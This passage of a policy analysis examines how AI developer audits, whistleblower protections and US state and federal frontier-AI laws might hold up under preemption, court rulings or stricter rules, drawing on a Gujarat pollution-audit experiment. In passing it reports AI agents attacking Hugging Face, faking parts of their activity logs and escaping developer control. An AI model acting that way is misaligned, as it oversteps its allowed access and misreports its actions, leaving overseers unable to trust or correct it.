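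The emissions estimate is less certain than the honesty estimate. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raise it, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers also introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

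A government could copy much of this design for AI. It could assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a levy on developers, and hire a second team to repeat some of their tests or reread a sample of their logs. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as they would with a frontier developer.

The measurement is harder to copy. Gujarat's auditors compared a number with a legal limit, whereas an AI auditor may have to judge whether a developer followed a framework that the developer wrote. If the framework promises outside testing "where appropriate", even an honest auditor may have to pass a company that did none. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a related objection from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association. He said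 at a December event that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards.

### Which auditors find more violations?

Who pays for an audit affects what auditors report in other industries too. For *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when one of them had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

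Nobody assigned these auditors at random, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment in Gujarat. A factory may have fewer violations at its second audit because it fixed some after the first. A brand might also choose to pay for the audits of suppliers it already distrusts. But the finding on payment agrees with the experiment, and it comes from many more countries.

An auditor needs months to learn how an AI developer trains and monitors its models, but one who returns every year may become friendly with the staff and less willing to report problems. Keeping the same audit firm for several years while rotating the individual auditors would preserve some of the knowledge and reduce this risk.

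### What employees can add

Employees may know about information that a company did not show its auditor. Most of the evidence on whether insiders deter misconduct comes from accounting.

Jaron Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness*, studied companies whose employees had complained to the American government that they faced retaliation for reporting financial misconduct. Compared with similar companies that faced no complaint, these companies became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the improvement lasted at least two years.

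However, complaints usually coincide with other events that could also improve a company's accounts, such as a lawsuit, a new finance chief or closer attention from its auditor. Companies also tend to attract complaints in unusually bad years, so some would have improved anyway. Wilde's comparison with similar companies reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them.

Since 2010 the SEC has paid people whose information leads to a successful case 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. Some companies already faced a similar threat from whistleblowers, because state pension funds owned their shares and state laws rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee used these companies as the comparison group in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). They estimated that the federal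 programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at newly exposed companies by roughly a tenth to a fifth.

This result concerns rewards as well as protection, but the AI laws provide only protection. An AI researcher who reports a danger may keep her job but lose her colleagues' trust and the chance to work at a rival, and she gets no payment to make up for it. SB 53's whistleblower clause also excludes engineers who don't work on safety.

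Accounting fraud also has a clearer definition than unsafe AI development. An employee who sees invented sales knows that the company has broken the law, but one who sees a shortened safety test may not know whether the framework allowed it. Specific promises would help employees as much as auditors by showing them what counts as a violation.

### Who will audit AI developers?

Illinois is the only state so far to require independent audits of frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance, starting in 2028. The act also sets requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). These requirements make the audit stronger than a private review that a company can hide. According to Crowell & Moring's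 *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state's emergency agency and attorney general share oversight and enforcement. The act also provides civil penalties.

The weak point is that developers select and pay their own auditors, an arrangement that Duflo and colleagues tried to remove. A developer that dislikes its auditor in 2028 can look for another in 2029, and auditors will know this. Illinois already charges large developers fees, so legislators could collect audit payments the same way and let the state assign the auditors. Keith reports that Utah lawmakers are also considering how to prevent this conflict of interest.

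Illinois may also struggle to find enough auditors. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026), a newspaper column, argues that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. Accounting firms know how to audit but have little experience of testing frontier models, while groups such as METR know how to test models but have little experience of auditing. Experts also move between the parties. Since working on the Carnegie report on SB 53, one contributor has joined Anthropic and another OpenAI, according to Ziosi. This suggests that experts with no ties to a developer could be hard to find, though it doesn't make either contributor biased.

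California is trying to build a profession of AI auditors before requiring anyone to use them. SB 813, one of two bills Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page allows these organisations to accept market-rate payment from the developer they assess, but not payment that depends on the result. A developer could still hire a more lenient organisation next time. Gujarat's plants could get the reports they wanted this way, without a contract that specified the result.

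Each of these organisations must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods and relevant sources of funding, but the act doesn't require the report to include findings about individual developers. Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, but the act gives them a reason to do so. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit that followed the agency's standards as relevant evidence, though not as conclusive. That could create demand for audits and also for lenient auditors, since a developer would rather show a court a favourable report.

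The second bill, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page, auditors can't check their own work or take on a client if they have an interest, other than reasonable payment, that could impair their independence. They must state what they couldn't examine. They give their report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require them to send the state a copy.

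Legislators weakened the bill's limits on auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier draft barred this for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars it only while the person is taking part in the audit. Developers can offer salaries that few audit firms could match, and an auditor could now start negotiating for a job with a developer days after signing a favourable report on it.

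The register resembles safeguards that Gujarat already had. Gujarat also required auditors to be certified, and its regulator could strike off dishonest ones, but those powers had little effect while nobody repeated the auditors' measurements. California's agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor and refer it to the Attorney General, but the act does not provide for routine back-checks. It does forbid audit firms to retaliate against employees who report misconduct to the state, so employees may also warn officials.

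*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators inside AI companies, which could give outsiders a closer view. Anthropic committed to doing so unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates what such access can reveal, since outsiders had little other way to learn that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But no law gives evaluators a right to enter, so each company decides whom to admit and can influence what they may publish.

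President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

| Arrangement | Who picks and pays the auditor | Access | Who sees the result | What follows a bad finding |
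| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat's usual system | The plant | Three visits a year | Plant and regulator | Fines or closure, if the report is honest |
| Gujarat's experiment | Researchers pick; a central fund pays | The same, with back-checks | Plant and regulator | The same penalties, with better evidence |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Set by statute | The act includes publication rules | The attorney general can enforce the act |
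| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | Agreed with the developer | Agreed with the developer | No automatic penalty |
| California AB 1405 | Usually the developer | Agreed, but the auditor must state gaps | The developer | No automatic penalty for the developer |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer decides whom to admit | Inside the company, on agreed terms | Agreed with the developer | The developer decides |
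| White House accord | Apparently the developer | No legal right | No legal duty to publish | No legal penalty |

Illinois comes closest to the Gujarat experiment in access and consequences, but it keeps the payment system that failed there. Capable evaluators could still find more in practice under the voluntary arrangements if a developer gives them wide access, but a developer has most reason to restrict access when it has something to hide.

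### Which checks would survive a change in the law?

An audit requirement can last for decades. American law has required audits of listed companies since the 1930s, and investors, lenders and a large auditing profession now depend on them. After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, Congress also created a body to inspect the auditors. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished that body, but the Senate removed the provision.

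AI audits have no comparable group of users yet. If Illinois repealed its act before the first audits in 2028, few firms would have built a business on auditing. After several years of audits, auditors would have staff to pay and would lobby to keep the requirement, as Patashnik's theory predicts. The act does start with broad support. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and Malackowski and Malackowski note that both Anthropic and OpenAI backed it.

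Based on the earlier cost model, developers would still probably drop many audits once a repeal removed the penalty, because audits cost money every year and can produce bad news. Insurers or large customers could keep some audits going by requiring them in contracts. SB 813 might help too, because a developer could still use an audit in its defence if California repealed SB 53.

California's register depends more on other laws. AB 1405 defines an audit by reference to the controls a company needs "for compliance with state law". If the Legislature repealed SB 53, the register would remain, but auditors would have much less frontier-safety law to check companies against. Their methods would survive in published standards and their staff's experience, so a later government could introduce compulsory audits more quickly.

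Employees' rights may last longer because many of them come from general laws. Illinois amended its existing Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports of violations of the AI act, according to LegiScan. If the AI act no longer applied, employees would still be protected when reporting other illegal conduct, but not when reporting that a company had departed from its safety framework, unless that also broke another law. An employee can usually sue over retaliation without waiting for an attorney general to act, so non-enforcement weakens these rights less than it weakens fines.

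Courts can still narrow whistleblower protections. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so someone who had told only a manager was not covered. California's SB 53 expressly protects some internal reports, which makes the same result less likely there.

Voluntary access is the easiest check to remove. A developer could end it by not renewing an evaluator's contract, which would give its rival a reason to do the same. Anthropic has already withdrawn its pledge to pause development. Chief executives also made the evaluator pledges during a period of intense public concern about AI. A developer could make its pledge harder to abandon by giving evaluators a multi-year contract that lets them publish their findings and announce if the company cuts off their access.

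## What would federal preemption, a court ruling or stricter rules leave standing?

By early December 2026, neither Congress nor a court had overridden the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, although the Trump administration had worked against state AI laws for a year. A federal statute could replace most of the state duties with similar federal ones. A free-speech ruling could do more lasting damage, because it would bind Congress as well as the states. Stricter rules would keep nearly all the duties but give developers new reasons to withhold bad news.

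### Federal pressure without a statute

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. The federal law must come from Congress or from an agency using power that Congress gave it. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that an executive order alone could not block state AI rules. EPIC is a campaign group that has opposed each federal attempt at preemption.

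President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that treats a state law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. A policy statement gives an agency's reading of the law, and judges can disagree with it. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law.

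These threats probably have more effect on states still deciding what to do. Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and let whistleblowers sue. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but failed in the Senate. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent. Keith reports that he plans to reintroduce it next session, so the letter may only have delayed it.

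Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered AI used in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and before any court ruled, the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies on notices. EPIC says the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. Legislators had postponed the original act in 2025, before the executive order, so the lawsuits probably sped up a retreat that was already under way. As with the rules for internet providers, disclosure requirements lasted longer than limits on conduct.

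The executive order leaves all the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force. A developer that stopped complying because of the order would be taking an unwise risk, since the state could sue over the violations if a court later rejected the federal argument. Most developers will probably keep filing, but they may spend less on new safeguards, because a credible threat to the law makes a costly investment harder to justify even if the law survives.

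### Ceiling preemption: the June draft

Congress, unlike the president, can override state AI laws. A federal law is a ceiling if it bars states from imposing their own duties on the same subject, including stricter ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to the yearly defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The freeze would have suspended state duties without replacing them with federal ones.

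On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. In exchange, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this ban could override all three state frontier laws. The ban and the federal transparency and audit duties would all have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

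An expiry date weakens a law's influence on costly practices. In the earlier cost model, an expected penalty of just over 3 a year under a permanent law was enough to make the company adopt the practice with a yearly benefit of 10. Under a three-year law, the expected penalty would have to be about 12 a year, because the company has only three years of avoided penalties to set against the cost of starting. The draft allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so if the model's figures are in millions of dollars, twelve days of violations could produce a penalty that large, though it would influence the company only if the company expected it to be imposed.

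The state laws would normally come back into force when the freeze ended, unless the legislatures had repealed them. But the states might be less ready to administer them. Cal OES would have received no reports for three years, and New York would have had little reason to keep staff in DIGIT. Fiefia, one of 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter against the freeze in June, objects to its length for a different reason. He told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states could not respond to new risks in the meantime.

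### Ceiling preemption: the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan later divided the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk is H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July. Many of its definitions follow California's closely, but its duties are mostly stricter:

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who carries the heavier duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
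| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it leads to death or injury | Always reportable |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
| Usual deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Independent checks | None required | Yearly audit; for the very largest developers, also a licensed verifier's report at least every six months |
| Ban on false statements | Any materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Knowingly inaccurate statements in a transparency report |
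| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Who can sue | California's Attorney General | The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Power to stop a model | None | The Secretary of Commerce, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |

The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable as a loss of control under the federal definition, but Cal OES decided that it fell below California's threshold. The spending test would cover a start-up that has raised billions but sells very little. It would not cover a company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent only $800 million on AI in three years, although California treats such a company as a large developer.

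In exchange, section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new" because they predate the federal act. Developers would reply that a ban on enforcing state laws makes little sense if it spares the three laws its sponsors had in mind. Developers have the better argument about the sponsors' purpose, but many judges give more weight to a bill's wording than to a summary from a sponsor's office.

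The switch from state to federal rules could leave a gap. Section 9 has no delayed start, so state duties could lapse the day the act became law, while developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and arrange an audit. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. Developers would owe federal transparency reports immediately, but the most useful part of those reports describes assessments under a framework that might not exist yet. A company releasing four models a year could release all four before its framework was due. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, asked Congress not to preempt the state laws until the replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases.

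Most developers would probably leave their frameworks online during that year, since doing so takes little effort and they would soon need a federal version. They would be more likely to stop submitting the quarterly summaries of internal risk, because state offices could no longer demand them and there might be no federal official ready to receive them.

Once the federal duties began, a larger danger would be that they shrank while the bar on state rules stayed in place. The bill lets an Under Secretary of Commerce raise, but not lower, the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. An Under Secretary who disliked the law could propose thresholds that only two or three developers met. Opponents of the change would have grounds to sue, because the bill requires the thresholds to cover the developers who present catastrophic risk. If the Under Secretary won, states still could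 not impose duties on the exempted companies.

State attorneys general could opt in and sue for the federal penalties, which offers some protection if the federal government declines to enforce the act. But if the US Attorney General later sued over the same violations, the state's case would pause. A binding federal settlement could then end the state's case, so a lenient settlement could protect a developer better than no federal case would.

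Some state powers would remain. Section 9 does not list whistleblower protection among the three areas, so California's Labor Code provisions should stay in force, though employees would have fewer enforceable state duties whose violation they could report. General consumer protection laws and state rules for AI that a state government buys would also continue to apply. California could therefore put safety conditions in its own contracts, such as four weeks of outside testing, even if it could no longer require that testing by law. A developer could decline the contract, so this would work only if the state bought enough AI for developers to accept its conditions.

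### Floor preemption after the November elections

In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both chambers, of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published a plan to rewrite section 9 as a floor, so that the federal act would override weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in place. She had not released the full text by the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

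A federal law that set only minimum standards would probably preserve all six duties and strengthen some of them. The federal 72-hour deadline would replace California's 15-day one. California's ban on false statements would remain in force because it is broader than the federal ban. California could also keep its duties for the company with $600 million in revenue that fell outside the federal spending test.

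Courts would still have to decide what counts as more protective. They might compare the laws duty by duty, which would produce the results above, or compare each state's law as a whole with the federal act. Under the second approach, a developer could argue that SB 53 is weaker overall because it requires no audit, and so escape its stronger parts. Trahan could prevent this by specifying a duty-by-duty comparison in the bill. Even then, it would be hard to rank an Illinois audit with better publication rules but a weaker standard for the auditor's expertise against the federal one.

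A federal floor would help the effects last mainly because state laws would act as a backup. If a later official raised the federal thresholds or stopped enforcing the act, California and New York could keep enforcing their own laws. Industry groups want to avoid this arrangement. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the 1 December panel that the real question was whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not". Under a floor, a developer might still face several sets of forms and deadlines. It would probably run one set of tests that met the strictest standard and then file separate reports, because repeating a report costs far less than repeating a test.

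Trahan's version is unlikely to pass. Politico reported, in coverage summarised by Lau and colleagues, that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that she might proceed without him. Democrats would be four votes short of the 60 they normally need to end debate in the Senate, and far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. None of the three speakers on the December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

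### What a free-speech ruling would remove

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Judges often apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech. Few laws survive this test, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly written to serve a compelling interest.

*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set a test that is easier for states to meet. Ohio had disciplined a lawyer for advertising that clients injured by a contraceptive device would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the punishment for that omission, holding that a state may require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly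 burdensome. Appeals courts have since applied the test to requirements with other purposes, including health and safety.

The Court narrowed the *Zauderer* test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had ordered licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or cheap state services that included abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. It also rejected a rule requiring unlicensed centres to disclose that they had no licence. That statement was factual, but the Court found that the harm the rule was meant to prevent was hypothetical and the burden too great. It said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

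A developer could use *NIFLA* to argue that catastrophic AI risk is hypothetical too. California could respond by citing the intrusions of 2026. None was a catastrophe, but they showed that models had escaped their developers' control, which is one of the three forms of catastrophic risk in SB 53.

A closer precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these reports compelled companies to state opinions on contested political questions. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. In a 2025 settlement, the state agreed not to enforce those reporting requirements, but companies still had to post their terms of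 service.

Keeping a required report confidential does not protect the requirement from a First Amendment challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful content and to write a plan to reduce the risk. The state argued that the assessments were confidential, but the court answered that businesses still had to write them, and that a company's opinion about the harm its service might do is not purely factual.

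xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law on training data, is a direct test for AI. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. AB 2013 is easier to defend than SB 53 in one respect, because a dataset's source and size are facts about a product. A safety framework contains more judgment.

That makes the framework the most open to legal challenge of the six duties. A developer must explain how it decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, much as X had to explain how it defined extremism. California would reply that a model's help with building a biological weapon is not a political opinion, and that the framework describes how the company runs its own business. The distinction is good, but the tougher test that the Ninth Circuit applied to climate-risk reports in November 2026 makes it less secure.

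The summaries of internal-use risk look vulnerable under the reasoning in *NetChoice* because a company must give its own assessment of a danger. Transparency reports would probably survive only in part. The release date and supported languages should pass the *Zauderer* test, but the summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments face the same objection as the framework. Incident reports are safer because they mostly record events, although a developer must also explain why it thinks the event qualifies. An audit law that requires access to records regulates conduct more than speech, but a requirement to publish the auditor's opinion is easier to challenge. Whistleblower protection mostly protects speech rather than compelling it.

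If a federal judge ruled against the framework duty, the ruling would generally release only the developers that sued, because of a 2025 Supreme Court decision. But an appeals court's reasoning binds later judges in its region, so other developers in California could soon win the same relief. The rest of SB 53 would stand, including its ban on false statements where they amount to fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect.

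If a court struck down SB 53's publication duty under the First Amendment, developers would probably keep posting frameworks for at least a year or two, as British companies did with quarterly reports, but they could make the frameworks vaguer with less legal risk. Congress could not restore the duty by copying SB 53 into the FRONTIER Act, because the First Amendment would apply to that law too. The ruling could therefore last through several changes of government.

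Legislators could respond by requiring developers to disclose facts, such as how many days outside evaluators tested a model, who those evaluators were, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviewed. Or they could regulate the tests themselves, since a rule requiring four weeks of testing does not compel a company to express an opinion. Developers that defeat a disclosure rule might therefore end up with rules they like less.

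### Stricter rules and the fight over evidence

On 21 August 2026, a month after its agents' attack on Hugging Face became public, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. The company wants developers to monitor frontier models for signs of serious incidents during training and evaluation, and it wants stronger protection against models that get around a company's internal security controls.

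The monitoring duty would address a weakness in SB 53, which gives developers no reward for finding their own incidents. However, OpenAI's definition is fairly narrow, covering conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". It might exclude an agent that took over a computer to run its own programs without reading anything private. The request also came only ten days before the Legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, so it carried little risk of immediate new costs.

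OpenAI stood to gain from the rule it proposed, because it was already rebuilding its monitoring after the attack and the rule would have cost rivals with weaker systems more. This self-interest doesn't make the proposal a bad one, and it can help a practice last, since a company that has paid for a safeguard has a reason to want its competitors to pay too. According to Chen, OpenAI also hinted that state laws could become a blueprint for a national standard.

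Other proposals go much further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for measures ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence. A licensing system would require a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is milder, because it lets a company proceed until the Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could then suspend a model for up to 45 days, and a final order could suspend it for 90 days at a time. Violations could bring fines of up to $10 million a day.

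People who favour stronger rules disagree about whether disclosure should come first. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that governments should use policy to produce the evidence they lack. They recommend more disclosure of safety practices, protection for outside researchers who test models, and monitoring of harm after release. Legislators could then write stricter rules for problems the evidence had confirmed, and avoid writing today's mistaken ideas into law. SB 53 reflects similar reasoning, and several of the same researchers worked on the report that Governor Newsom commissioned before it.

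*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a demand for strong evidence can become an excuse for delay. Tobacco companies called for more research for decades while evidence of harm accumulated. AI developers also control much of the evidence about their own models and can choose what to publish. Some risks leave no record until the first disaster, so a legislature that waits for proof will act on them too late to prevent it. The paper supports registration, risk assessments and incident reporting as early steps. Casper and his colleagues and those who want strong evidence before regulation both favor disclosure now, but they disagree about how much proof a government should need before it does anything stronger.

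Cal OES will send its first yearly incident report to the Legislature in 2027. If legislators waited for a second report and then passed a stricter law that started the following January, it would bind developers from 2029. By then, a company releasing four models a year would have released twelve under SB 53. But if legislators acted early, a licence based on the tests of 2026 could soon become useless, and companies would have to keep running those tests until someone changed the rule.

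Experience in 2026 partly supports both sides. The FRONTIER Act borrows much of its structure and wording from SB 53, but SB 53 produced much less evidence, because the year's main incidents came to light without it. This supports the view that disclosure can prepare for regulation, but only if the definitions are broad enough to cover the cases that matter. A legislature could also decide in advance what would trigger stricter rules, such as a second loss of control at the same developer. Otherwise, each new report can be used to argue for waiting for the next one.

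Stricter rules could also make the reports themselves less candid. Suppose a test suggests, but not conclusively, that a new model is dangerous. A developer that reports the result risks bad publicity under a pure disclosure law. Under the FRONTIER Act, it also risks a 45-day suspension, which would cost about $125 million at the $83 million a month in the earlier example. If reporting the result raises the chance of a suspension by 10 percentage points, it costs the developer about $12.5 million on average. Hiding the result for 60 days might bring $60 million in fines, but with only a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the average cost is $6 million. Hiding the result is therefore cheaper than reporting it, and not running the test at all is safer still for the developer.

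A similar problem arises when regulators base future standards on current reports. If a developer discloses eight weeks of outside testing, regulators may make eight weeks the minimum for everyone, including that developer's next model. The developer might therefore promise only four weeks and do the other four without disclosing them. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because each good performance raises the next target.

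Fear of future rules can also improve conduct, as it probably did at the American factories that cut their carbon emissions after publication. The difference is partly that those factories had already begun reporting measured emissions, so they could look better mainly by getting cleaner. AI developers have more control over what outsiders see. The FRONTIER Act would reduce that control at the largest companies, because a licensed verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. But a developer would still choose its own verifier, which creates the conflict of interest that weakened Gujarat's pollution audits.

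### What the EU would keep in place

If every American legal requirement lapsed, the EU would still require evaluations and incident reports for the most capable models on its market, and signatories of its Code of Practice would still write safety frameworks. A developer that sells the same model in Europe and America would find it hard to drop the evaluations in America alone. The EU's fines, which are much larger than the American ones, could account for most of the penalty that remains in the cost model.

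Americans would lose much of what they can now read, since most EU disclosures go only to the regulator. European law would not protect most staff in California from retaliation, because they work under American employment contracts. The EU AI Act is also weaker for models that never reach the European market, such as those a developer uses in its own research or releases only in the United States. Internal use matters more, because some of the riskiest work may happen before any release.

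These are the likely results for each duty, leaving the EU's own rules aside:

| Duty | Federal pressure only | Ceiling: FRONTIER Act, July text | Floor: November plan | Free-speech ruling | Stricter rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Stays | State duty ends; federal duty follows up to a year later | Stays, with the stricter terms | Most exposed; most developers would probably keep a vaguer version | Stays, probably with official minimum contents |
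| Transparency report | Stays | Federal report replaces it | Stays | Basic facts probably stay; risk summaries exposed | Stays, though more detail may go only to regulators |
| Internal-use summary | Stays, but officials can neglect it | Goes to the Commerce Department after a possible gap | Stays | Exposed despite being confidential | Stays, but developers have more reason to be guarded |
| Incident report | Stays | Federal report with broader definitions, after a possible gap | Stays, with broader definitions | Probably stays | Covers more events, but reporting one costs more |
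| Independent audit | Illinois duty stays and begins in 2028 | Federal yearly audit replaces it | Stays, though the laws may be hard to rank | Auditor's access probably stays; publication exposed | Stays, perhaps as a condition of a licence |
| Whistleblower protection | Stays | Stays, with fewer state duties to report as violated | Stays | Stays | Stays |
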